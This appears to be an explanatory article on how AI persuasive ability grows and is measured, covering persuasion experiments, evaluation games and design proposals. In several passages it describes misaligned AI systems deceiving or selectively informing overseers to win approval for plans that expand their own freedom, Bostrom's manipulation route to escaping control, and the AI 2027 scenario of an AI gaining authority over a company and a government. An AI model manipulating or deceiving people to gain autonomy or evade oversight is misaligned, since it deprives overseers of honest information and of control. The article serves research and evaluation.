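# How AI persuasive ability grows, and how AI systems could use it to win support for their own plans

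## What is persuasive ability, and why does it matter in an AI?

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them. Advertisers, lawyers, election campaigners and charity fundraisers do it for a living, and nearly everyone does it in daily life. The persuader is the person or AI system trying to change someone's mind, and the persuadee is the person they are trying to persuade. Persuasive ability is how well a persuader succeeds, and it varies widely between people.

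Large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also persuade people. Hackenburg (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that the most advanced of these systems are now more persuasive in conversation than human experts in persuasion. Their skill matters more because they also have far more time for each person than human persuaders do. Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, pointed out that friends and partners probably shape a person's views far more than advertisements do, and that this kind of influence is limited by the hours of personal attention it requires. A company whose chatbot talks to millions of people every day could come fairly close to giving each of them an articulate friend, which no campaign can do.

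However, industries have already spent decades refining advertising and political messaging. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of research on persuasion by language models, Jones and Bergen (2024) acknowledged that AI might add very little to what those industries do, or that AI messages on opposite sides of a dispute might cancel out. Barnes argued that humans should not be easy to talk into important changes of behaviour after a short exchange with someone they do not trust, because our ancestors evolved among people who would have gained by manipulating them.

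### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed and Brown (2024) called current definitions of AI persuasion unclear, with good reason. Some writers use "persuasion" only for honest argument. Jones and Bergen use it more broadly, because a person or model instructed to change someone's opinion will probably mix honest and dishonest methods, and an experimenter needs a word for the mixture.

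In this scheme, influence is the broadest category. It includes coercion, such as threatening someone with a gun, which is not persuasion. Persuasion is influence that works through a person's own thinking and that they could in principle resist. Rational persuasion offers reasons openly. Manipulation deceives people or bypasses their judgment instead of giving them reasons they can inspect, and deception is the kind of manipulation that produces false beliefs.

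An example shows where these boundaries are clear and where they are not. Suppose a small firm uses an AI system to process its bills, and the system recommends paying any bill under £500 without waiting for the manager's signature.

In the first version, the system tells the manager that last year the firm paid forty bills late and was charged a fee each time, and that automatic payment would have avoided the fees. All of this is true, the manager can check it against the accounts, and the system has left out nothing relevant to the decision. This is persuasion without manipulation, however skilfully the system argues.

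Suppose the manager's checks also caught three fraudulent bills last year, and the system does not mention them. Every sentence it writes is still true. Jones and Bergen give the selective use of facts as an example of where there is no bright line between rational and manipulative persuasion. Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, counts true but misleading claims as part of persuasion. Linch also includes a subtler practice, choosing which facts to go and find. For example, the system might propose a trial in a month when fraud is rare, and then report the results accurately.

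One test for manipulation, which Jones and Bergen take from the philosopher Daniel Susser and colleagues, asks how the person would see the persuasion afterwards. Someone persuaded by openly stated reasons understands why they changed their mind and stands by the new belief, while someone who was manipulated feels "played". A manager who later heard about the three fraudulent bills would probably feel played, since that fact could easily have reversed the decision. Applying the test takes judgment, because all advocates choose which facts to present, and a salesperson whom everyone knows to be selling deserves more leeway than an adviser who seems neutral, as AI assistants usually do.

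In the third version, the system writes that the firm's auditor has already approved the change, which is false. This is deception, at least in its effect. If a person had written it, we would also ask whether they knew it was false, but researchers dispute whether language models have beliefs or intentions at all. Jones and Bergen therefore drop the requirement of intent. They concede that this stretches the ordinary meaning of deception, since it includes hallucinations, the falsehoods that models produce incidentally. They use the term "strategic deception" for the more worrying case, in which the system can produce the true answer but selectively produces a false one when its instructions or rewards favour the falsehood. An experimenter can look for this without settling what goes on in a model's mind, by changing the incentive and seeing whether the falsehood disappears.

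El-Sayed and Brown observed that existing safeguards prioritize harms from the outcome of persuasion. The method can matter even when the outcome is good. If automatic payment really does save the firm money, the outcome is harmless, but a manager who agreed because of a nonexistent approval never got to decide on the merits. The University of Birmingham's web page *Super-persuasive AI* is more lenient and presents manipulation as potentially good when it serves good ends, such as healthier eating. This example gives the principle little support, since there are plenty of true reasons to eat better.

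### How a language model learns to persuade

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers. In the first phase of training, developers run hundreds of billions of words or more through it and adjust the numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. Those words include speeches, advertisements and arguments about almost everything, so the model also learns persuasive language. The next phase, post-training, shapes how the model behaves. Developers may give it examples of good replies to imitate, or let it produce replies and reinforce the ones that score well. People cannot grade millions of replies by hand, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to score them. For an ordinary chatbot, the score usually estimates which reply a user would prefer. In persuasion research, it can estimate how far a reply will shift the listener's opinion.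 In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 models, some of them post-trained specifically for persuasion, on 707 political issues.

AI systems can also become more persuasive without anyone intending it. Barnes warned that training on naive customer feedback will tend to create systems that tell people what they want to hear and leave their misconceptions in place. A favourable rating shows that an answer convinced the rater, so when raters cannot tell a correct explanation from a merely convincing one, training rewards both. Barnes treated this as a special case of the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend. A system that pursues other objectives is called misaligned.

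### Four levels of ability

To say how persuasive an AI system is, one needs something to compare it with. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, proposed four levels:

- The median human.
- The median professional at the professional's own task, such as a salesperson making a sale or a diplomat in a negotiation.
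- The peak human, meaning the best in a particular line of work. Linch's examples include Henry Kissinger and Zhou Enlai in diplomacy and Bill Clinton in face-to-face political conversation.
- The superhuman, meaningfully better than the peak human in several important respects.

These levels are crude, as Linch says, because persuasion is a loose family of skills that includes arguing a point in a chat window, building a relationship over months, directing attention, and starting a movement. Kissinger would not necessarily have made a good comedian, and an AI system can likewise be better at one of these skills than another. Linch estimates that the systems of mid-2026 are somewhere between professional and peak human in laboratory conversations, but between median and professional in the wider world.

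A superhuman persuader would win over more people than the best human could in the same position, but it would still fail with many of them, particularly those with strong reasons to say no. Similarly, the best chess programs beat every grandmaster but would lose to a decent player if they had to start without a queen. Linch asks readers to picture a system substantially better than Clinton at politics or than Zhou at diplomacy. This sets aside "hypnosis machines" and "cognitive exploits", inputs that would hijack a person's thinking the way malicious code hijacks a computer.

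The levels also don't measure reach. A system with only professional-level skill that holds ten million conversations a day may change more minds than any statesman. Barnes similarly argued in 2021 that even without superhuman skill, AI systems could have a very large effect on opinion if people spend a lot of time with them.

### How the idea developed

People worried about persuasive machines before chatbots could persuade anyone. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed "social manipulation" as one of six "superpowers" that would help an AI system take control of the world, alongside others such as hacking and strategic planning. According to *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, Bostrom thought a system could use social manipulation to escape human control, get support and encourage the actions it wanted. An ability counted as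 a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, which is far more than Linch's top level requires.

Bostrom treated persuasion as one ability of an already powerful machine. In *Persuasion Tools*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo (2020) considered a nearer and less dramatic possibility, in which people use much weaker AI systems to persuade one another. In the post, which was labelled "speculation", he forecast that the tools would probably improve slowly, defences would improve as well, and society's collective reasoning would get worse, though not massively.

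Barnes then defined "highly competent persuasion" as succeeding about half the time in getting a person who knows the AI might be lying to trust it above other sources for the next few days. Two milder versions relied on long acquaintance. One was a companion with as much influence over someone's opinions as a charismatic and opinionated partner. The other was an assistant so dependable on everyday matters that its user also deferred to it on questions the user could not check. Barnes estimated the chance that each would become feasible at least a year before AI could plan over long horizons, giving 15% for highly competent persuasion and 30% for each milder version, but called the figures "very made-up". Barnes also thought persuasive AI was perhaps ten times less dangerous to society than standard alignment failures.

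The idea reached a wide public on 25 October 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on social media that he expected AI to reach "superhuman persuasion" long before it surpassed people in general intelligence. He added that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes", but gave no dates. Lee (2023), in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*, reported the post for Fox News as a warning.

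Two years later, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Altman described a different concern, that if the whole world talks to one model, and the model keeps learning from the world, it might subtly convince people of something without any intention behind it. The host, economist Tyler Cowen, replied that as a professor he found people "pretty hard to persuade".

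*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) returns to the idea of a powerful AI in a detailed fictional scenario where a misaligned system gains authority over a company and then a government. The system does this through good advice, well-timed evidence, lobbying and office politics. The blogger Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's writers, explained this choice in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. Alexander described charisma as an ordinary human skill that an AI system could learn, but feared that readers would exaggerate the claim into godlike hypnosis and then dismiss it. Alexander also wrote that AI systems could use this skill to build support for the automation plans they preferred.

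### Plans that need human consent

An AI-favoured plan is a course of action that serves an AI system's own objectives and needs human consent or cooperation. The bill-paying proposal could be one. Suppose the system learned in training to seek more freedom to act, because that freedom helped it finish its tasks. Paying bills unsupervised would then serve that objective, and only the manager can allow it.

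The plan might still be good, since the firm would stop paying late fees and the manager would get an hour back each week. In his essay, Alexander imagines a similar case on a much larger scale, in which a well-aligned superintelligence would push for rapid automation to cure cancer and create prosperity, and a misaligned one would push for it to gain an industrial base that no longer depended on people. Both would ask for money, factories and government support, and both could make much of their case with true statements.

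The manager therefore cannot judge the request by its honesty alone, because a system that serves the firm might oversell a sound idea, and one with other aims might argue for its plan entirely truthfully. The danger from the second system depends on how persuasive it is and whose ends it serves.

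## How can persuasive ability be measured?

Researchers usually measure persuasive ability with a randomised experiment, in which chance determines who talks to the persuader. Cheaper tests use a second AI system in place of the human listener, or have a judge assess the argument instead of measuring whether listeners change their minds.

### The standard experiment

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used the standard design to compare AI systems with human experts. Participants first rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100. A program then randomly assigned each of them to a text conversation with an AI system, a human persuader or, in the control group, a chatbot that discussed a non-political subject. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was human. The conversation lasted two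 to ten turns, typically about 14 minutes, and then participants rated the statement again.

Suppose 2,000 people rate the statement that Britain should build more nuclear power stations. Half of them discuss it with an AI system that argues in favour, and the other half chat about something else. The averages might come out like this:

| Group | First rating | Second rating | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
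| AI persuader | 42 | 54 | +12 |
| Control | 42 | 45 | +3 |

The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' second ratings, 54 − 45 = 9 percentage points (pp). Measuring only the AI group's change would give 12 pp, which is a third too high. The control group's ratings also rose although nobody argued with them, perhaps because answering the question once made them think it over.

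The error can be larger if researchers recruit only opponents of the statement. Some people who give it a 10 have misread the question or are in a bad mood, and they will probably give a higher number next time even if nothing has persuaded them. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A control group of similar opponents shows the same rise, so comparing the two groups removes this error.

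The first ratings are still useful, because chance rarely produces two groups with exactly the same starting point. Hackenburg and colleagues corrected for this with a regression, which in simplified form is:

second rating = constant + *b* × first rating + effect × treated + error

"Treated" is 1 for people who met the persuader and 0 for the control group. If *b* is 0.9 and the treated group started one point higher, the regression subtracts 0.9 points from the difference in second ratings. The full regression also accounts for the policy issue, the participant's earlier conversations in the study, and differences between individual persuaders and participants.

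Randomisation only keeps the groups comparable if people stay to the end. Between 3.5% and 5% of the participants left before giving a final answer, and in two of the four studies more of them left when their partner was human. If the people who left were the ones the human persuaders had annoyed, the humans would seem more persuasive than they were. Hackenburg and colleagues recalculated the results under extreme assumptions about who had left, and the AI systems were still more persuasive.

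An average effect of 9 pp can mean that everyone moved 9 points, or that one person in five moved 45 and the rest did not move at all. The average also depends on who takes part, so two studies with equally skilled persuaders could report quite different effects. Someone who starts at 95, for example, has almost no room to move further. In their earlier study of 19 models, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 pp overall, but by 26.5 pp among people who initially disagreed.

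### Signatures, money and manipulation

People can move a slider without giving anything up, so some researchers also measure what people do. In one of their four studies, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. They measured the persuasive effect as the difference in the average share donated. This shows that people will act on what they heard, but Linch objected that decisions about fractions of a pound may be a poor guide to larger donations.

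The most elaborate tests of this kind come from Google DeepMind. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants discussed a public policy, divided an imaginary investment between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements. Afterwards they could sign a petition or ask for professional advice. They could also give up part of their bonus to support their choice, for example by donating it to a campaigning charity in the policy study. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants this at the end.

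The model had a hidden goal in every conversation, such as winning support for the policy. In one version, it was instructed to use specific manipulative techniques. In the other, it was given only the goal and instructed not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The control group read cards with one-sided arguments, so the experiment measured the conversation's effect beyond that of reading such arguments. This is a stricter test than comparing against a chat about a neutral subject, and the model could have persuaded people even if the result was zero.

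Akbulut and colleagues reported odds ratios instead of percentage points. If 40 of 100 people change sides after talking to the model, the odds are 40 to 60. If 25 of 100 do so after reading the cards, the odds are 25 to 75, and the odds ratio is 2. Changing sides meant crossing the midpoint of the scale, so a move from 49 to 51 counted but a move from 10 to 45 did not.

In the policy conversations, both versions of the model changed opinions and won petition signatures more often than the cards did, but neither clearly increased donations. The model did best in finance and worst in health, where the version without manipulative instructions strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did. The researchers noted that the health cards, which imitated reviews from other users, were unusually persuasive. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries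 in 22 of 24 comparisons. A developer that tests its model on one topic in one country therefore learns little about how persuasive it is on other topics or in other countries.

They also measured manipulation directly, using a second AI system to search the policy conversations for eight techniques, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. This system found at least one technique in 30.3% of the model's replies when the model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it did not. Yet the model often changed about as many minds without those instructions as with them. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less successful than others, while those in which the model maligned a group of people were more successful. These correlations do not show which techniques work, because a model might turn to fear or guilt when a listener is already resisting.

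Google DeepMind (2026) says it bases its manipulation testing of new models on these evaluations. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four main risk domains, alongside cybersecurity, automated AI research, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

### Judged arguments and simulated listeners

Experiments with thousands of people are slow and expensive, and developers want results before each release. OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, a safety report from January 2025, reports a quicker test based on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. OpenAI collected posts and persuasive human replies, had its models write their own replies, and asked human evaluators to grade both from 1 to 5. A model's percentile was the probability that a randomly chosen reply from the model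 got a better grade than a randomly chosen human one. OpenAI's models scored between the 80th and 90th percentiles.

This measures how persuasive an argument looks to a bystander. The evaluators did not necessarily hold the opinion being challenged, so they could rate a reply highly even if it would not have changed the original poster's mind. The percentile also measures how often a model wins but not by how much, so it is a poor measure of how far a very good persuader exceeds the best humans. Testing a single written reply also misses the added persuasive effect of conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

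Other tests use no human judges. In the game MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and another plays someone who has just received $100. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* (February 2025) reports that GPT-4.5 obtained a payment most often, in 57% of its conversations, by asking for as little as two or three dollars. OpenAI's deep research system took the largest share of the money, 21%, so which model ranks higher depends on whether one counts payments or dollars.

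MakeMeSay tests covert steering. One model tries to get another to say a secret codeword, such as "crate", and wins if the other model says it but can't guess afterwards what the codeword was. GPT-4.5 won 72% of these games and deep research won 24%. However, the other model can say the codeword without changing any belief or agreeing to anything.

The larger doubt about both games is whether GPT-4o, which played the victim, can be manipulated in the same ways as a person. This doubt applies to simulated persuadees in general, which are models that play a human with some opinion and report whether that opinion has changed. Using them lets researchers run thousands of conversations cheaply and test forms of manipulation that would be unethical to try on people.

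Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, checked whether such tests agree with one another. They adapted nine published methods, including both games, and ran them on the same fifteen models, from small ones to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. They compared the resulting rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was 0.25 among the eight methods that gave stable results, and seven models came first on at least one of the nine. Among the five most advanced models, the average correlation was zero.

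Even the details of a single test could change how models rank. One test measures how far a model can persuade a simulated person to eat less meat. The models' ranking when that person was easy to persuade had a correlation of −0.30 with their ranking when the person was stubborn.

Some of the agreement that did exist may have little to do with persuasion. One test measured how well models persuaded a simulated listener about social and political claims. Its ranking of the models correlated at 0.90 with their ranking on general tests of knowledge and instruction-following, which was higher than its correlation with any other persuasion test. Persuasion requires general ability, but a persuasion test that mostly measures general ability adds little information.

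Regulators will have to decide which of these scores to trust. Dementaviciute and colleagues note that, under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, providers of the most capable models commit to assessing harmful manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also lists manipulation as a malicious use of AI. A developer could get a low score on one of these tests and conclude that its model is safe, even though another test would have ranked it near the top.

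### Ability and propensity

Part of the disagreement arises because most tests mix two properties. Ability is how well a model persuades when it tries. Propensity is how readily it tries, or uses manipulation to succeed. For example, if a test asks models to play a con artist, a model that refuses and a model that plays the role badly both collect no money, so the result doesn't distinguish low propensity from low ability.

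Dementaviciute and colleagues recommend reporting refusals separately, because a low manipulation score may reflect strong safeguards in a model that could manipulate very well. In one of the nine methods, each model had to write paragraphs supporting false factual claims, and a simulated reader then answered a question about the claim. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the falsehood instead of supporting it in 64% of its paragraphs, which lowered its score. When it did argue for the falsehood, it convinced the reader 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. Claude Fable 5.1 declined more often, in 84% of cases. It was among the top two models on four of the five tests of honest persuasion and among the bottom two on all three reliable tests of manipulation.

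Developers can also separate a model's ability to persuade from its willingness by testing it before its final safety training. OpenAI did this with o3-mini, which obtained payments in 79% of MakeMePay games before the company added its safety measures, and in a smaller share afterwards. Someone who gets around a model's refusals in order to misuse it has something closer to the version without those measures.

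A model's propensity to persuade has to be tested separately from its ability. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) presented the Attempt to Persuade Eval, developed at the research organisation FAR.AI and several universities. The eval prompts a model to persuade a simulated user of one of 600 statements, ranging from harmless facts to incitement to mass murder. Another model then classifies whether each message is an attempt to persuade, regardless of whether the user changes their mind. Its classifications matched those of human annotators 84% of the time.

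GPT-4o tried to persuade the user on 59 of the 100 most clearly harmful topics. When the researchers asked it to help directly with the same acts, it refused every time. Its safeguards apparently covered helping with a crime but not encouraging one. A test that measured only whether persuasion succeeded would have missed this problem if the simulated users had not changed their minds. The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

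One hundred of the statements were about undermining human control of AI, and most models argued for them when told to. Kowal and colleagues caution that this measures whether models obey an explicit request. A misaligned system might build trust over a long time, or give subtly bad advice as an assistant, without being asked to persuade.

*Emergent Persuasion* (2025) describes a variant that comes a little closer to this, since its instructions do not tell the model to persuade. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, made no attempts to persuade on the clearly harmful topics, even when the researchers altered its internal activity to make it behave in an "evil" or sycophantic way. This is mildly reassuring about one small model, but a model with its own objectives would have little reason to promote terrorism to strangers. It would argue for things that served those objectives, and the test topics were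 not chosen with any model's objectives in mind.

### Why the scores can mislead

Participants in experiments sometimes give the answers they think the researchers want. Someone who has just heard 14 minutes of argument for a policy can easily guess which answer that is. A control group doesn't remove this problem, because people who chatted about a neutral subject don't feel pressure to give that answer. Comparisons between two persuaders are less affected, because both groups feel that pressure.

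Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again months later and found that part of the AI systems' effect on opinions remained. They consider this hard to explain by politeness or inattention, and it is a good argument that some of the effect was real. But most of the effect had faded by then, so we cannot tell from the follow-up how much of the original shift was politeness and how much was a real change of mind that did not last.

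Paid participants may give a persuader more attention than it would normally get. In the study of 19 models, participants could stop after two turns and still collect their fee, but they continued for seven turns on average, which suggests that they found the conversations interesting. Still, they had signed up for paid surveys, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would hold long, fact-filled political discussions with an AI system outside a paid study.

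Most persuasion experiments consist of one conversation between strangers. In February 2025 OpenAI wrote that it was reconsidering its persuasion tests because the real influence operations it had detected often depended on repeated exposure or emotional reliance. It is hard to say whether testing a single conversation makes AI look more or less persuasive relative to people. It may underestimate an AI companion that someone talks to every evening, but it also leaves out the trust that human persuaders have among friends and colleagues.

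A low score may only reflect weak elicitation, which is the work of getting a model to perform at its best. When Hackenburg and colleagues simply told models to be as persuasive as they could, the average effect was 8.34 percentage points. When they told the models to concentrate on facts and evidence, it was 10.60 points. They also had a reward model choose among at least a dozen candidate replies at each turn, which raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9.

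Technical limits can have the same result. Dementaviciute and colleagues capped the length of messages in one debate test, and the models ranked quite differently when the cap was lifted. Linch points out that GPT-4o did far better in a covert experiment on the real ChangeMyView forum than OpenAI's evaluators' rating suggested. Evaluators can't be sure they have found the best instructions for a model, so a high score is much stronger evidence that a model is persuasive than a low score is that it isn't.

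Ethics limits how realistic persuasion experiments can be, and better methods cannot remove that limit. Akbulut and colleagues ruled out causing real harm to participants, so they used fictitious charities and supplements and small sums of money. Nobody can responsibly test whether a model could talk real people into joining a terrorist group, so Kowal and colleagues used simulated people. The evidence is therefore least realistic for the most dangerous kinds of persuasion.

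### Testing whether an AI can win approval for a plan

None of these tests reproduces the situation of the manager deciding whether an AI system may pay bills without a signature. Unlike a survey participant, the manager knows the business, can check the accounts and ask colleagues, and will face the consequences of the decision. A test of whether an AI can win approval would therefore need participants with real authority over a decision that matters to them. A control group would receive the same plan in a neutral memo, to separate the plan's appeal from the AI's skill in arguing for it.

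The test would also need both good and bad plans, because a high approval rate isn't worrying if the plans deserve it. Suppose managers who read a neutral memo approve 70% of good plans and 20% of bad ones, while managers who hear from an AI advocate approve 85% and 60%. The advocate raises approval of both kinds of plan but narrows the gap from 50 points to 25, so it makes managers worse at telling good plans from bad ones. A system that explained the plans clearly and honestly should widen the gap.

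To find out whether a system pushes its own interests, researchers could vary what it stands to gain. They might offer it more freedom to act if the manager approves one version of the plan and nothing for another, then compare how it describes the two. Jones and Bergen use the same idea to identify strategic deception. The comparison should cover omissions, such as leaving out the three fraudulent bills, as well as falsehoods. The instructions should not tell the system to persuade anyone, or the test would again measure obedience.

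Such a test would have to last for weeks, long enough for the managers to come to rely on the system. At the end, a colleague could show the managers everything the system had left out, and the researchers could count how many withdrew their approval.

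## What makes one model more persuasive than another?

The most detailed evidence comes from *The levers of political persuasion*, the study of 19 models that Hackenburg and colleagues published in the journal *Science* in December 2025. Its three experiments had 76,977 participants, or 42,357 different people, since some took part more than once. Apart from a control group, each participant met a model that argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Chance decided which model they met, what training and instructions it had, and whether it knew anything about them, so the researchers could estimate what each of these added. The average effect was 9.4 percentage points, and these were the main gains:

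| What changed | Gain in persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in training | +1.59 pp |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.50 pp |
| A reward model choosing the replies of open models | +2.32 pp |
| A reward model choosing the replies of commercial models | +0.63 pp |
| Training open models to imitate successful conversations | +0.26 pp (possibly chance) |
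| Instructions to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | +2.29 pp |
| Information about the listener | +0.43 pp |

### Larger models

Researchers often measure a model's size by the computation used in its first phase of training, which is roughly six arithmetic operations per adjustable number in the model for each piece of text it processes. The smallest model in the study, Qwen1.5-0.5B, has half a billion adjustable numbers and processed 2.4 trillion pieces of text, which took about 7 × 10²¹ operations. Training the largest, xAI's Grok-3, took an estimated 64,000 times as many.

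For each tenfold increase in computation, the persuasive effect rose by 1.59 pp on average, with a 95% interval from 1.07 to 2.13:

effect = constant + 1.59 × log₁₀(computation)

Because persuasiveness rises with the logarithm of computation, each further gain of 1.59 percentage points requires ten times as much computation. Hackenburg and colleagues also fitted a curve that could bend, but it did not predict the results any better than a straight line on this logarithmic scale.

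The relationship was clearest among open models that the researchers had post-trained themselves, all in the same way, where the gain was 1.83 pp per tenfold increase. Among models that companies had post-trained, the gain was only 0.32 pp, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, so there may have been no gain. Companies post-train their models in different and mostly secret ways, which can matter more than size. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had an effect of 11.76 pp, while GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger, had effects of 10.51 and 9.05 pp.

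GPT-4o also beat its own earlier version, from August 2024, by 3.50 pp, although the two are thought to be the same size. We can use the slope to work out how much extra computation would have produced the same gain:

3.50 ÷ 1.59 ≈ 2.2 tenfold increases, and 10^2.2 ≈ 160

Seven months of changes to post-training increased persuasiveness as much as training a model with roughly 160 times the computation, though the two ends of the slope's interval give about 40 times and 1,900 times. Hackenburg and colleagues could not see what OpenAI had changed. If the company was only trying to make a better chatbot, the system became more persuasive without anyone intending it, which is what Barnes warned about.

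The slope is based on models released up to May 2025, and newer ones differ in more than size. Many now reason through a problem in writing before they reply. In a 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with human experts, but did not test whether this reasoning makes a model more persuasive.

An earlier study by Hackenburg, Tappin and others, published in *PNAS* in 2025, examined single written messages and found that further increases in model size added less and less persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that size may help more in conversation, which is plausible because a model that writes only one message never has to answer an objection. In the *Science* study, conversation was 52% more persuasive than a written message for GPT-4.5, and 41% more persuasive for the smaller GPT-4o.

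Some researchers have found no advantage for conversation. Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, described an experiment in which neither dialogue nor customised messages did better than a single basic argument. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the studies with conflicting results on this point were smaller than theirs.

### Training a model to persuade

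The most effective training method that the researchers tried themselves used a reward model. It worked like this:

1. They gathered 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade someone, along with each person's opinion before and after.
2. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to read part of a conversation and predict how far the person's opinion would move. This copy was the reward model.
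3. In a new conversation, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies to each message, or 20 in the last experiment.
4. The reward model scored the replies, and the system sent the one with the highest score.

The persuading model learns nothing from this. All of the gain comes from choosing well among replies that it could already write. If the persuasiveness of those replies follows a bell curve, the best of 12 will be about 1.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 20 about 1.9. The reward model will not always pick the best one, so for 12 replies the gain per turn is roughly:

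gain ≈ 1.6 × *r* × *s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the replies' persuasiveness, and *r* is the correlation between the reward model's scores and how persuasive the replies really are. If a model writes 12 nearly identical replies, *s* is close to zero and choosing among them gains almost nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that this is why the method did so little for commercial models, whose post-training makes their replies more consistent.

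A reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, by about half. This was enough to match or exceed the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was trained with about 50 times the computation. A small model presumably writes some good replies among many poor ones, and the reward model filters out the poor ones.

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. This is only partly true, because their method used a large model, a version of GPT-4o, as the reward model, and training it took tens of thousands of conversations with measured results. However, the method could also be made stronger. The reward model chose only among replies written under the same instructions, so it could not choose between a story and a statistic based on which suited the moment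 better.

The researchers also trained open models to imitate 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations, with almost no effect. One possible reason is that a conversation can succeed because the listener was easy to persuade, and a model learns nothing useful from copying it. The reward model had the advantage of also learning from conversations that failed.

### Knowing the listener

Tailoring arguments to each person made AI models only slightly more persuasive in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Many people had feared that AI would persuade this way, after widely publicised claims that the firm Cambridge Analytica had targeted individual voters in 2016. The researchers tested three methods. They gave models the participant's first rating and written reasons for it, trained models on conversations that included details such as age, gender and party, and gave the same details to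 the reward model. On average, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than 1 point.

They infer that different people mostly respond to the same arguments, since tailoring only helps if people respond to different ones. Another likely reason tailoring helped little is that models without the personal details could still learn what participants thought during the conversation. The experiment therefore measured the benefit of knowing about someone in advance, which may be small once the conversation has started.

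A smaller experiment gave a much stronger result. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), participants debated either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64.4% of the pairs that were not tied. In a debate about universal basic income, for example, it presented the policy to a middle-aged black Democrat as a matter of economic justice and individual freedom. The magazine Reason reported that GPT-4 did about as well as a human when it had no personal information.

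But with a sample of 900, the interval around 64.4% runs from about 56% to 72%. These figures also compare each version of GPT-4 with people rather than with each other, so one version could easily show a clear win and the other a draw even if the two differ very little. The *Science* study directly compared models with and without personal information and had far more participants, so its small estimate is probably closer to the truth for a single conversation.

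Tailoring an argument to the listener can make it less persuasive. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with 407 people, an AI assistant argued against an expert's recommendation in a fictional scenario. The assistant was less persuasive when it framed its advice around the listener's interests and background, and also when it took a warm tone. When it did both, it was more persuasive than expected from the two separate losses.

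The results might differ for an assistant that remembers someone for months, but the closest test so far lasted five days. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's model received summaries of their earlier conversations, another's received a summary of a long questionnaire, and a third group's had no information about them.

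Memory did not make people feel closer to the model. In a final task, people had to suggest new uses for a household object, and the model offered suggestions, some of them impossible. Memory did not make people accept more of the impossible suggestions. They did accept slightly more of the plausible ones, but this was one of many exploratory comparisons and may be due to chance.

After the first day, people with either kind of personalised model were less inclined to follow its advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model feels intrusive when it seems to know someone too soon. This cannot explain the result in the memory group, because its model had nothing to remember yet. The researchers note that the instructions to personalise may have changed how that model talked.

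Time had a clearer effect than memory. In all three groups, people felt closer to the model and became more willing to take its advice as the days passed. If this continues over months, an office assistant could gain influence over a manager just because the manager uses it every day.

A persuader could also use its memory more deliberately than these models did. *MERIT* (2026) describes a system that keeps four records for each listener: past conversations, current trust and receptiveness, which strategies have worked, and how the listener makes concessions. We can't infer from five days of friendly advice how well a system like this would work on someone over a year.

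### Facts, stories and values

In the *Science* study, each model received one of eight sets of instructions. One told it only to be as persuasive as possible. The others told it to present facts and evidence, tell stories, point out that other people agree, appeal to the listener's moral values, draw out the listener's views before arguing, use techniques from parliamentary debates, or use any combination of these.

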